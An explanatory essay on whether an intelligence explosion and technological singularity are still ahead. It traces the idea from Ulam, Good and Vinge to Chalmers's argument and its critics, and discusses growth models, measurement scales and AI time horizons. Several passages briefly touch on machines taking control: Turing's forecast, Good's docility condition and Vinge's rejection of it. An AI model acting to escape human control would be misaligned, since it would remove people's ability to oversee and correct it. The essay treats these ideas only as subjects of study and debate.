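# Is an Intelligence Explosion Still Ahead? How to Judge the Singularity Hypothesis

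## What an intelligence explosion and a singularity are

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of AI systems helps build a better one faster. The technological singularity, in its historical sense, would be a break in human history caused by machines far more intelligent than people. The singularity hypothesis holds that an intelligence explosion will happen and lead to this break. In its usual form, it also holds that the break is still entirely in the future.

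Until recently, the hypothesis was hard to test because no AI system did a noticeable share of AI research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) reports that leading AI companies increasingly talk of having an AI system do more of the work of designing its successor, and several technology executives said during 2026 that the singularity had begun.

### Where the idea came from

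The term "singularity" in this sense goes back to an obituary. John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on game theory, quantum theory and early computers, died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote an account of his life for a mathematical journal. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. That sentence is the only record of the conversation. Ulam does not date the conversation or make clear which of them chose the word, and the sentence does not mention intelligent machines.

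*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, cites the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. It also credits the British statistician Irving John Good with a first description, in 1959, of an intelligence explosion.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the later, widely quoted version of Good's argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence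 far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his guess that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" looks more accurate today.

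The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and a year later he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that history would reach a transition as impenetrable as the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He stated the idea in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for four routes: computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress,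 whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb. He quoted Good's passage, including the condition that the machine be docile, but rejected that condition because he thought such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience with the book *The Singularity Is Near*. In its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), he describes the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil rests the forecast on long-run curves of technical progress more than on Good's loop, and he expects people to merge with their machines, where Good had expected the machines to leave people behind. (He reprints Good's passage too,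 but stops just before the condition.)

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has since taken on many meanings. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in the literature. Most of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish between an infinite value in an equation, a point beyond which prediction fails, and a break in history.

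In mathematics a singularity can be a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. Kurzweil's example is the function 1/*x*, which grows past every limit as *x* shrinks towards zero. A growth process can behave this way in time. Suppose that a program doubles in ability after one year, doubles again after six months, then after three months, and so on, each wait half as long as the last. The waits add up to two years:

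1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

In theory, then, infinitely many doublings occur before the end of the second year. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, so only a finite number can occur in any finite period, however steep the curve looks.

Hardly anyone expects growth to become infinite. Sandberg wrote that few, if any, find infinite progress plausible, Kurzweil states that his growth rates stay finite, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field takes the vertical line literally. Modellers believe that such a curve might fit the facts well over a long stretch and then stop fitting, much as an exponential curve describes the early growth of a population that will later run out of food. A critic who objects that nothing physical becomes infinite is right about the mathematics, but this doesn't refute the claim that the curve might fit a long stretch of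 history. Sandberg complained in 2009 that people were dismissing the whole subject because of this objection.

The horizon sense of "singularity" is Vinge's. If beings smarter than humans decide what happens next, humans cannot work out what that will be. Yudkowsky (2007), in a short essay on rival schools of singularity thought, illustrates the argument with chess. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level. The image comes from black holes, whose event horizons hide whatever lies inside. *The technological singularity definition* (2016) derives the term itself from black holes rather than from mathematics. That fits Vinge's 1983 column but fits Ulam's sentence badly, since Ulam and von Neumann were both mathematicians and "essential singularity" was a standard term in the mathematics of functions.

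The horizon is hard to test because it depends on who is looking and from where, and it moves as the observer moves. People in 1900 could not have foreseen much of 2000, yet those who lived through the century never crossed a horizon. The chess argument also proves less than it seems to, because a spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it would beat him.

The remaining sense of "singularity" is a break in history. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilization. Vinge compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. The hypothesis is about a singularity in this sense, which requires neither an infinite quantity nor total unpredictability. The definition is vague as stated, because "radically" sets no threshold.

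A forecaster who mixes the senses of "singularity" can contradict himself. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends the past trend in computer chips to 2099, beyond the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the horizon view by assuming that the future is predictable, and the explosion view by assuming that progress keeps its old pace after smarter minds take over research.

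### How the explosion would cause the break

An intelligence explosion is a process, and the singularity is the break it is supposed to produce. Yudkowsky argues that human intelligence has been the source of all technology so far, so a technology that improves intelligence feeds back into its own source. Vinge had already made the same point by comparing humans with other animals. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials even faster would outpace humans by a similar margin.

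The causal story has four steps. First, AI systems take over a growing part of AI research. Second, the research keeps accelerating because each system is better at it than the one before. Third, this process continues until it produces superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Fourth, superintelligence transforms science, industry and politics so quickly that it causes a break in history.

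Any of these can fail even when the earlier ones hold. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems contribute to the design of their successors, with or without human help. It may happen without an explosion, and Ord uses the term to include cases in which people still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains soon stop. An explosion might also stop short of superintelligence, and superintelligence does not strictly need an explosion. Sandberg describes a model in which machine ability rises at a steady rate. People pay it little attention while it is far below the human level, and it then passes through the fairly narrow human range in what looks like a jump. Good's three steps cover at most the first two links, which is one reason the philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt the argument with explicit premises.

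### How people make an AI system, and where AI can join in

A modern AI system is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Researchers choose the network's design, gather data and write the training code. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the numbers so that the network's outputs come closer to examples in the data or score higher on set tasks. The finished network is in effect a file, and a company can run as many copies of it as its chips allow.

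Both stages use compute, the computing power for training AI systems, running them or testing research ideas on them. Researchers learn what works largely by testing ideas, and each test occupies chips that could have been used for something else.

AI progress comes from more compute and from better use of it. Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI performance a developer obtains from a given amount of compute. If a new training method reaches the old test score with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Research staff look for such methods, and AI systems can contribute most directly to this work. Ord lists some modest early cases: Andrychowicz and colleagues used AI in 2016 to find better procedures for adjusting a network's numbers, and Fawzi and colleagues used it in 2022 to design a faster way of multiplying matrices, the operation that makes up most of the computation in a training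 run. More recently, AI has helped write the code for new systems and has run experiments to improve existing ones. Researchers describe how much of a job a system can do alone by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes with a stated probability.

What sets this research apart from most other kinds is that its results enlarge the workforce. In the models that Ord reviews, the amount of AI labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency:

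*L* = *C* × *A*

Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. The copies find a way to double their efficiency, so the same chips can now run 20,000. Whether this larger team finds the next doubling faster depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find and whether the copies have to wait for compute to test their ideas. Much of the dispute between believers and sceptics is about these two factors.

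Ord cautions that the formula describes, strictly speaking, a labour explosion, because it counts more workers of the same quality. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves the design of chips, or speeds up the production of chips. The loops have different delays. A software improvement takes effect once a company has trained a new model, while more chip production means building factories. Forethought therefore expects automation to reach software first and chip production last. A software intelligence explosion would need only the quickest loop, with AI progress accelerating through better software alone while chips and human researchers are held fixed. If the software loop is too weak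 for that, adding better chip technology might be enough, or an explosion might need all three loops and go only as fast as factories can be built. The generation time of a loop is the time from one system to the successor it helped to build.

### Four possible answers

A person who asks whether the event is still ahead can arrive at any of four answers.

- It lies wholly ahead. AI may already help researchers, but the help does not yet feed on itself, and the break will come later if the loop closes. This is the standard form of the hypothesis.
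- It is under way. Each system already shortens the work on the next, and the break is building up over years instead of arriving on a day. Kurzweil was saying something close to this in 2005, when he wrote of being in the early stages of the transition.
- It is behind us. To defend this with the historical sense intact, one has to point to machines far more intelligent than people and to the rupture they caused. It is easier to defend with a looser definition. One of Sandberg's nine meanings puts the singularity at the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, and such a moment could well be in the past.
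- It cannot happen. Some hold that machines cannot think at all, a position for which Vinge cites Roger Penrose and John Searle. Others accept thinking machines and argue that the loop must fade or hit a limit.

The last answer is stronger than most sceptics need, because it is much easier to show that a singularity will not happen than that it cannot. Vinge himself sketched a future in which it never occurs because nobody manages to automate the design work and hardware progress levels off, and he gave a talk on that possibility in 2007.

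The answers also depend on which event is meant. An intelligence explosion could be under way with the singularity still ahead, or it could begin and die out without leading to a singularity. If one person says that it has started and another replies that daily life looks much the same, the first may mean the explosion and the second the singularity, and both may be right.

Choosing among the four answers takes a series of checks, each of which relies on those before it. The first is to state the claim so that some observation could count against it. The next three are to test whether Good's conclusion follows from his premises, to choose an equation for the growth and work out what it implies, and to judge how far past trends can support a forecast. Two quantitative checks follow. One is whether returns to research are high enough for the loop to accelerate, and the other is whether a bottleneck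 such as compute, experiments or chip production would slow the whole process however fast the rest became. The next step is to look for a ceiling, a level of capability that the process cannot pass, and for any reason why the process could not start at all. It is worth measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research, and deciding which answer the evidence favours, only after these checks.

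## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

A singularity forecast can turn out wrong only if it specifies something to measure. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, follows the 2012 volume by Eden, Steinhart and colleagues in splitting the claim into three parts: a quantity, an acceleration in its growth, and a discontinuity in human history that results from this acceleration. Thorstad is a critic of the hypothesis, but the scheme does not favour his side. In the version he examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems, and the discontinuity comes when systems orders of magnitude more intelligent than people control human destiny.

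Someone can accept one part of the hypothesis and reject another. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, gives the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but sees no discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the step would matter no more than earlier rises in complexity. Eden also lists quantities that various authors believe to be accelerating, including intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic output and the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. Two people who agree that there is acceleration may therefore be talking about different quantities.

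### Relative and absolute growth

"Growth rate" usually means relative growth, the percentage change over a period. By that measure, a rise from 1 to 2 is as fast as a rise from 2 to 4, since both are doublings. Absolute growth is the difference between the start and end values, so a rise from 1 to 2 matches a rise from 2 to 3. An exponential curve accelerates in absolute terms, because each doubling adds more than the last, but its relative growth rate stays constant. Whether exponential progress counts as "accelerating" therefore depends on which kind of growth the speaker means.

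The choice makes a large difference to the forecast. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing exponentially at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. He contrasts this with a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the relative growth rate keeps rising. In that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Most authors who write about an explosion mean this faster kind of growth. The growth also has to last, because a few years of rising growth rates followed by a plateau would be real acceleration but might still end far short of any break in history.

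### Which quantity?

Good had general intelligence in mind. Psychologists have some basis for the idea in humans, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. It is much less clear that a single factor ranks machines. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) concede that no precise and objective measure of general intelligence extends far beyond the human range, and they use the common-sense notion instead.

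Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, states the argument without the word "intelligence". It uses two capacities, which he calls G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it. Programming ability might be an example. H is something people care about, such as a kind of scientific reasoning, and a large enough rise in G always brings some rise in H. If both conditions hold and nothing interrupts the process, G and H both explode. The link between G and H is then a factual claim that needs its own evidence. Chalmers finds it more plausible for scientific ability than for the capacity to be happy.

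Another candidate is skill at learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. The measure also accounts for how hard it is to apply old experience to the new tasks, and it makes sense only over a stated range of tasks. Even human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. On this definition, a company could make its systems far more capable by spending more on data and compute without making them any more intelligent.

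Benchmark scores are easier to obtain, but Chollet objects that developers who know the test in advance can get a high score through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) nevertheless makes the most formal attempt at a testable claim. It fixes a public set of tests, freezes the procedure, and measures capability by how far error has fallen towards the lowest achievable level. A singularity occurs if capability, or its rate of growth, goes to infinity by a finite date. The attempt is useful because data could contradict it, but the metric doesn't suit the definition. If error can't fall below a minimum, capability has a maximum and can't go to infinity, however fast AI improves.

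Loosemore and Goertzel use research output as their concrete measure, asking how fast AI systems make discoveries compared with people. This measure is close to what the hypothesis is about, but discoveries differ in importance and there is no agreed way to add them up.

Recent modellers favour efficiency because it lets them avoid the question of what intelligence is. But their models describe a growing supply of AI labour, and Ord thinks an explosion in intelligence itself still has to be modelled. Even unlimited efficiency might leave a system weak at tasks whose answers can't be graded automatically, because much recent training depends on automatic grading.

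Believers in an intelligence explosion disagree about whether speed alone counts as greater intelligence. Chalmers defines intelligence so that merely running a mind faster doesn't make it more intelligent, while Loosemore and Goertzel count the faster mind as more intelligent because it gets more done. A thousandfold speed-up of a human-level system would therefore be a complete intelligence explosion by Loosemore and Goertzel's definition, but Chalmers's definition would not count it as one at all.

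### The same progress on different scales

People who agree on what to measure can still disagree about the numbers. Chess players and chess programs have Elo ratings, and underneath each rating lies a measure of playing strength. The odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Elo is the logarithm of strength, stretched so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

Elo = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + constant

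A program that gains 100 Elo points every year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise tenfold every four years, which is exponential growth. Ord finds it unclear which description of chess progress is better.

The example weakens Thorstad's argument that intelligence grows slowly because exponentially growing compute has produced only linear Elo gains. Measured by the odds of winning, the same gains are exponential. That doesn't help believers much, because they would have to explain why the odds of winning are a better measure of intelligence. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks what large multiples of intelligence are supposed to mean. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent over that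 period.

Chalmers had already conceded that for any measure on which the explosion argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He proposes using only measures that agree well enough with intuition, but intuition is too imprecise to be a basis for choosing between Elo ratings and odds of winning.

Which of two systems is more capable, and when one overtakes the other, are the same on any scale that keeps systems in the same order, but the shape of the growth depends on the scale. A quantity that grows as e^(e^t) grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithm grows as e^t, an ordinary exponential, and the logarithm of that grows as *t*, a straight line. "A thousand times more intelligent" also depends on the scale, since in base-ten logarithms it means three units more. For the same reason, rescaling the test errors can change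 the result of the growth test that Jafari and colleagues propose, although they state that it cannot.

The choice of measure matters less for a claim of growth to infinity at a finite date. If playing strength went to infinity by 2040, its logarithm would too. Ord calls two measures "similar" when neither can grow without bound unless the other does, and he shows that if one of them has a mathematical singularity, so does the other.

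### A harmless infinity

Two measures are not similar if the infinite range of one fits into a finite range of the other. Ord's example is mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system works on average before it makes a mistake. Suppose a program gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Tasks right | Average tasks per failure |
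|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The percentage rises in a straight line, while the average run between failures goes to infinity in month ten simply because the program stops making mistakes on tasks of this kind.

Physicists call an infinity that results from the choice of coordinates a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one at the event horizon, though it took decades to establish that. The infinity at the centre remains in any coordinates, and Ord calls it an essential singularity (a different use of the phrase from the one in Ulam's recollection). The infinity in month ten is a coordinate singularity, because it disappears when one counts correct answers instead.

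Time horizons call for the same caution. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measure them at a 50% success rate. They point out that if anyone builds an AI that can do every task human experts can do, at the required success rate, its horizon must be infinite because no task would be too long for it. The trend would then have to grow faster than exponentially and reach infinity on the day the AI was deployed. They add that such an AI could complete arbitrarily long tasks but would not be arbitrarily capable.

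Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human task time. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, always equal to about 69% of the mean time between failures. Ord has since dropped that assumption because agents seem to fail less often as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that horizon curves alone cannot show whether the failure rate falls during a task, since differences in difficulty between tasks would produce the same pattern.

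The warning applies whatever the exact formula is. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the benchmark, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. METR (2026), the research group that measures time horizons, reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. Nobody could observe an infinite horizon directly either, since the longest tasks in the benchmark take a person 16 hours.

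Forecasts can nevertheless depend heavily on this infinity. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines the AI Futures forecasting model. One of the model's parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the coding horizon is than the last. At 0.92, doublings get easier and the horizon reaches infinity at a finite date. At 1, growth is an ordinary exponential. With the other settings at their defaults, changing the parameter from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. METR warns that there is little data for choosing the value.

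### How large the break has to be

Chalmers defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. An AI that merely outdoes every living person falls well short of this. Loosemore and Goertzel look for an AI with 100 to 1,000 times the general intelligence of a human. They also use the mouse comparison but decline to say how far below us the mouse is, so the comparison is hard to use as a threshold.

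They make their multiples more useful by translating them into discoveries per year. At the 1,000 level, they suggest, an AI could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. (A thousand days is less than three years, but Einstein took about nine.) They care less about how quickly this level arrives, and would call even a century-long climb "an explosion of sorts". But they count the explosion only from when an AI fit to work in an AI research laboratory starts work there. Someone who includes the build-up before that will give an earlier date on the same facts.

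A much smaller change could still be dangerous. If AI made AI research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed there, each year would bring a decade of progress. That would not be a singularity by either of these thresholds, but Ord expects many of the same dangers from it.

### A claim that could fail

People often claim that AI is improving exponentially, so the singularity must be near. This claim doesn't specify what quantity is growing or on what scale it is measured. Even if AI is improving exponentially, its relative growth rate is constant, and most explosion models require a rising one. Another common claim is that machines will sooner or later be far more intelligent than people, and nothing will be the same afterwards. This claim can never turn out false because it sets no date or threshold.

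Ord's tenfold case suggests a better unit, the number of years that human researchers working alone would need to match one calendar year of progress in AI. This unit compares dates instead of scores, so it gives the same result in Elo, in odds or on any other scale that keeps systems in the same order. But once AI contributes to the research, nobody can observe how fast humans alone would have progressed, so the figure is always an estimate. It also loses its meaning for systems that people alone could never have built.

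In that unit, the claim could read as follows:

- **Quantity:** the pace of AI research, in years of human-only progress per calendar year.
- **Accelerated growth:** the pace keeps rising because each generation of AI systems speeds up the work on the next.
- **Discontinuity:** within twenty years of AI systems taking over most AI research, the pace reaches at least 100, discovery in the rest of science and technology speeds up on a similar scale, and the fate of humanity depends mainly on what AI systems do.

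The 100 is the lower figure from Loosemore and Goertzel. The twenty years is one choice within the "decades" that Chalmers allows, and a forecaster may choose another number as long as it is fixed in advance. If the pace rose tenfold and stayed there for all twenty years, the claim would be false. It would also be false if AI research sped up greatly while medicine and physics kept roughly their old pace, because G would have grown without H growing with it.

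## Testing the argument that smarter machines will build smarter ones

The usual reason for expecting AI research to keep accelerating is Good's argument, which is only a few sentences long. In 2010 Chalmers reconstructed it as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails.

### The three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" in his sense is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is superintelligence by his mouse comparison. The argument then runs:

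1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers deliberately keeps the time phrases loose. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and the conclusion allows for all three waits added together. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. A superintelligence built in 2300 would still fit his conclusion, so the argument can't support a forecast for this decade or be refuted by slow progress during it.

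A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money, and motivational ones, where people or machines don't want to build a successor or somebody prevents them. He thinks motivational defeaters are more likely. He admits in a footnote that the line between a defeater and a lack of capacity is not sharp. If AI+ systems never produced AI++ because they ran out of chips, one could call the shortage a defeater, which would leave the argument intact, or say that the systems never had the capacity, which would refute it.

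Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should produce it faster.

Several philosophers deny that a computer could do what a brain does. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose hold that human thought goes beyond any algorithm, and Hubert Dreyfus argues that it doesn't consist in following rules. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he points out that his premise doesn't require a conventional computer. If the brain exploits some exotic quantum process, as Penrose believes, then engineers could try to exploit it too. John Searle and Ned Block doubt that a simulated brain would understand anything, but Chalmers measures intelligence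 by behaviour. That seems fair here, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. People already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't refine that process to produce geniuses. Brain simulation has the same defect, because making a copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Brain simulation best supports the first premise but gives little support to the second, so Chalmers has to add that simulated brains on fast hardware would help researchers find a better method. Machine learning fits the second premise more easily, because developers can improve the learning procedure or train for longer. Companies now build their systems this way,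 so the premise looks stronger today than it did in 2010.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise contains Good's loop and depends on an assumption Good did not state. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which is that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose that humans score 100 on some measure of intelligence and that the best system they can design scores 110. This system is 10% better than its designers, so by the thesis it can design something at least 10% better than they could, which means at least 121. The next system reaches 133, and so on without limit. In symbols, let *G*(*x*) be the level of a system *x*, and let *G*′(*x*) be the highest level that *x* can create. The loop needs two conditions:

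*G*′(us) > *G*(us)

*G*′(*a*) / *G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*), whenever *a* is the more capable system

The first condition is that people can build something better than themselves. The second is that if one system is better than another by some factor, what it can build is better than what the other can build by at least that factor. If the first generation multiplies the level by 1.1, then *n* generations multiply it by at least 1.1 to the power *n*, so 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain.

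Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail. A 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

| Generation | Level if every gain is 10% | Level if each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

In the last column every machine is smarter than the one that designed it, but none ever passes 121.4. The gains shrink like the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never adds up to more than 2. The same sum lets infinitely many doublings fit into two years if each wait is half the one before, but here it limits the total gain, so even infinitely many generations would add very little.

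Gains that keep shrinking can still add up to a total without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any number, though it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. A sceptic who shows only that the gains get smaller therefore hasn't shown that their total has a limit, and even if a believer rules out a limit, growth may still be too slow to matter.

Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the explosion, but argues against them briefly. He expects a 10% gain in relevant abilities to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. For example, he says the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. He also expects intelligent designers to go straight to promising designs that are quite different from existing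 ones, instead of improving existing ones step by step.

A weaker version of the thesis is better. Chalmers points out that it only has to hold within one family of designs, and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Even a system well below human level overall could start the loop if it were good enough at improving AI systems, although in 2010 he thought it unclear whether any such system would exist.

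Even if the thesis holds, no growth rate follows, because the argument is stated in generations rather than years. The proof is equally valid whether those 49 generations take a month each, about four years in all, or thirty years each, almost fifteen centuries. Chalmers leaves "soon after" out of the formal version and brings it back with a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains. Without that premise, the argument establishes only a possibility, which depends on three conditions: some ability must amplify itself for long enough, the abilities people care about must rise with it, and nothing may stop the systems from using their abilities.

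### The first critics

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard an early version as a talk in New York and attacked it the next day on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009). He complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, gave no positive reasons for the premises, and let "defeaters" cover anything that humans or nature might put in the way. The argument then amounts to saying that something is true unless something else makes it false. (A reader in the comments, linking to a video of the talk, replied that Chalmers did define the three levels.)

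Chalmers answers much of this in the published paper. He gives the definitions and an argument for each premise, and he counts as defeaters only things that stop a system from using a capacity it already has. Pigliucci also accused him of extrapolating from computing power, but in the paper Chalmers rejects hardware trends as a guide because he thinks software is the main bottleneck. The complaint about vagueness still applies to the mouse comparison.

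A 2012 symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* produced 26 commentaries, which Chalmers answered in one long reply. He counted seven wholehearted sceptics, of whom only three engaged with his premises in detail. Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn feared that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that if intelligence requires these things, engineers can build them in. The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that a machine of one class can't create a machine of a higher class. But mice, apes and Einstein might all belong to the same class, so a machine could be much more intelligent than Einstein and still belong to it.

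Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who are not hostile to the hypothesis, raised a more damaging objection. Creatures can wonder about the origin of intelligence only on planets where intelligence evolved, so its evolution here is poor evidence that it evolves easily. Chalmers now gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relies mainly on brain simulation to support the first premise.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion is too weak to be interesting, since ordinary growth in human abilities would produce the same result anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores, one of Hanson's examples, have been rising by about three points a decade. At that rate they would rise 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people at the AI+ level but nothing close to AI++. He considered economic and cultural growth a stronger candidate, but saw no argument that it would speed up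 enough to produce AI++ within centuries.

In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz objected that the argument "proves both too much and too little", because by the same reasoning the singularity already exists. As Chalmers reconstructs the objection, superintelligent beings would run so many simulated worlds that most people with experiences like ours would be living in one. On this reasoning, we are probably simulated by beings who are already superintelligent, so the singularity has already happened in their world, and they will switch us off before we become a threat. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, in large batches, and would pose little danger to whoever ran them. He added that being switched off would count as a defeater anyway, which is true and shows how broad the argument's qualifier about defeaters is.

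Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, argued that machines could keep building smarter ones and still reach a limit, if each gain is exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each system in the sequence must exceed its maker's intelligence by at least a fixed amount. He is right as a matter of logic, but the definition only determines which systems count as the next generation. It doesn't show that anyone can keep building such systems, which is the point in dispute.

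Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. However, according to Awret (2012), in the symposium's *Introduction*, the engineer Igor Aleksander did argue that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. Chalmers's reply mentions only Aleksander's other points, that human-level AI is far off and that designing something smarter than people would require complete self-knowledge.

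The best test of the argument's form applies it to teaching. During a discussion at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience pointed out to Chalmers that teaching teachers is itself a kind of teaching. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could therefore train still better teachers, and a teaching explosion should follow, which no one expects. Chalmers suggests that nobody may know how to train the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better, perhaps because brains have limited capacity. Believers can reply that designing AI differs from teaching in both respects, and they may well be right. But because the two arguments have the same form, they need to support that reply with facts about AI design.

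As a fallback, Chalmers argues that even if no machine could think much better than a person, large numbers of very fast machines might come close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Such a being would matter, but his definition of intelligence excludes gains in speed, so its arrival would be a different event from the one he set out to prove.

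### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad addressed the proportionality thesis directly in 2024. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, and disputes only the assumed growth in intelligence. He first argues that the claim that intelligence will keep growing exponentially or faster is extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability, so believing it requires a great deal of evidence.

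There are four further reasons for doubt. First, good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He compares this to fishing in a pond where only the hard-to-catch fish remain, and stresses that they are harder to catch even for a better fisherman. Second, bottlenecks limit overall speed. If a tenth of a process can't speed up, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Third, materials, energy and the laws of physics set limits. Fourth, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains on measures like chess ratings, though this argument depends on the choice of scale.

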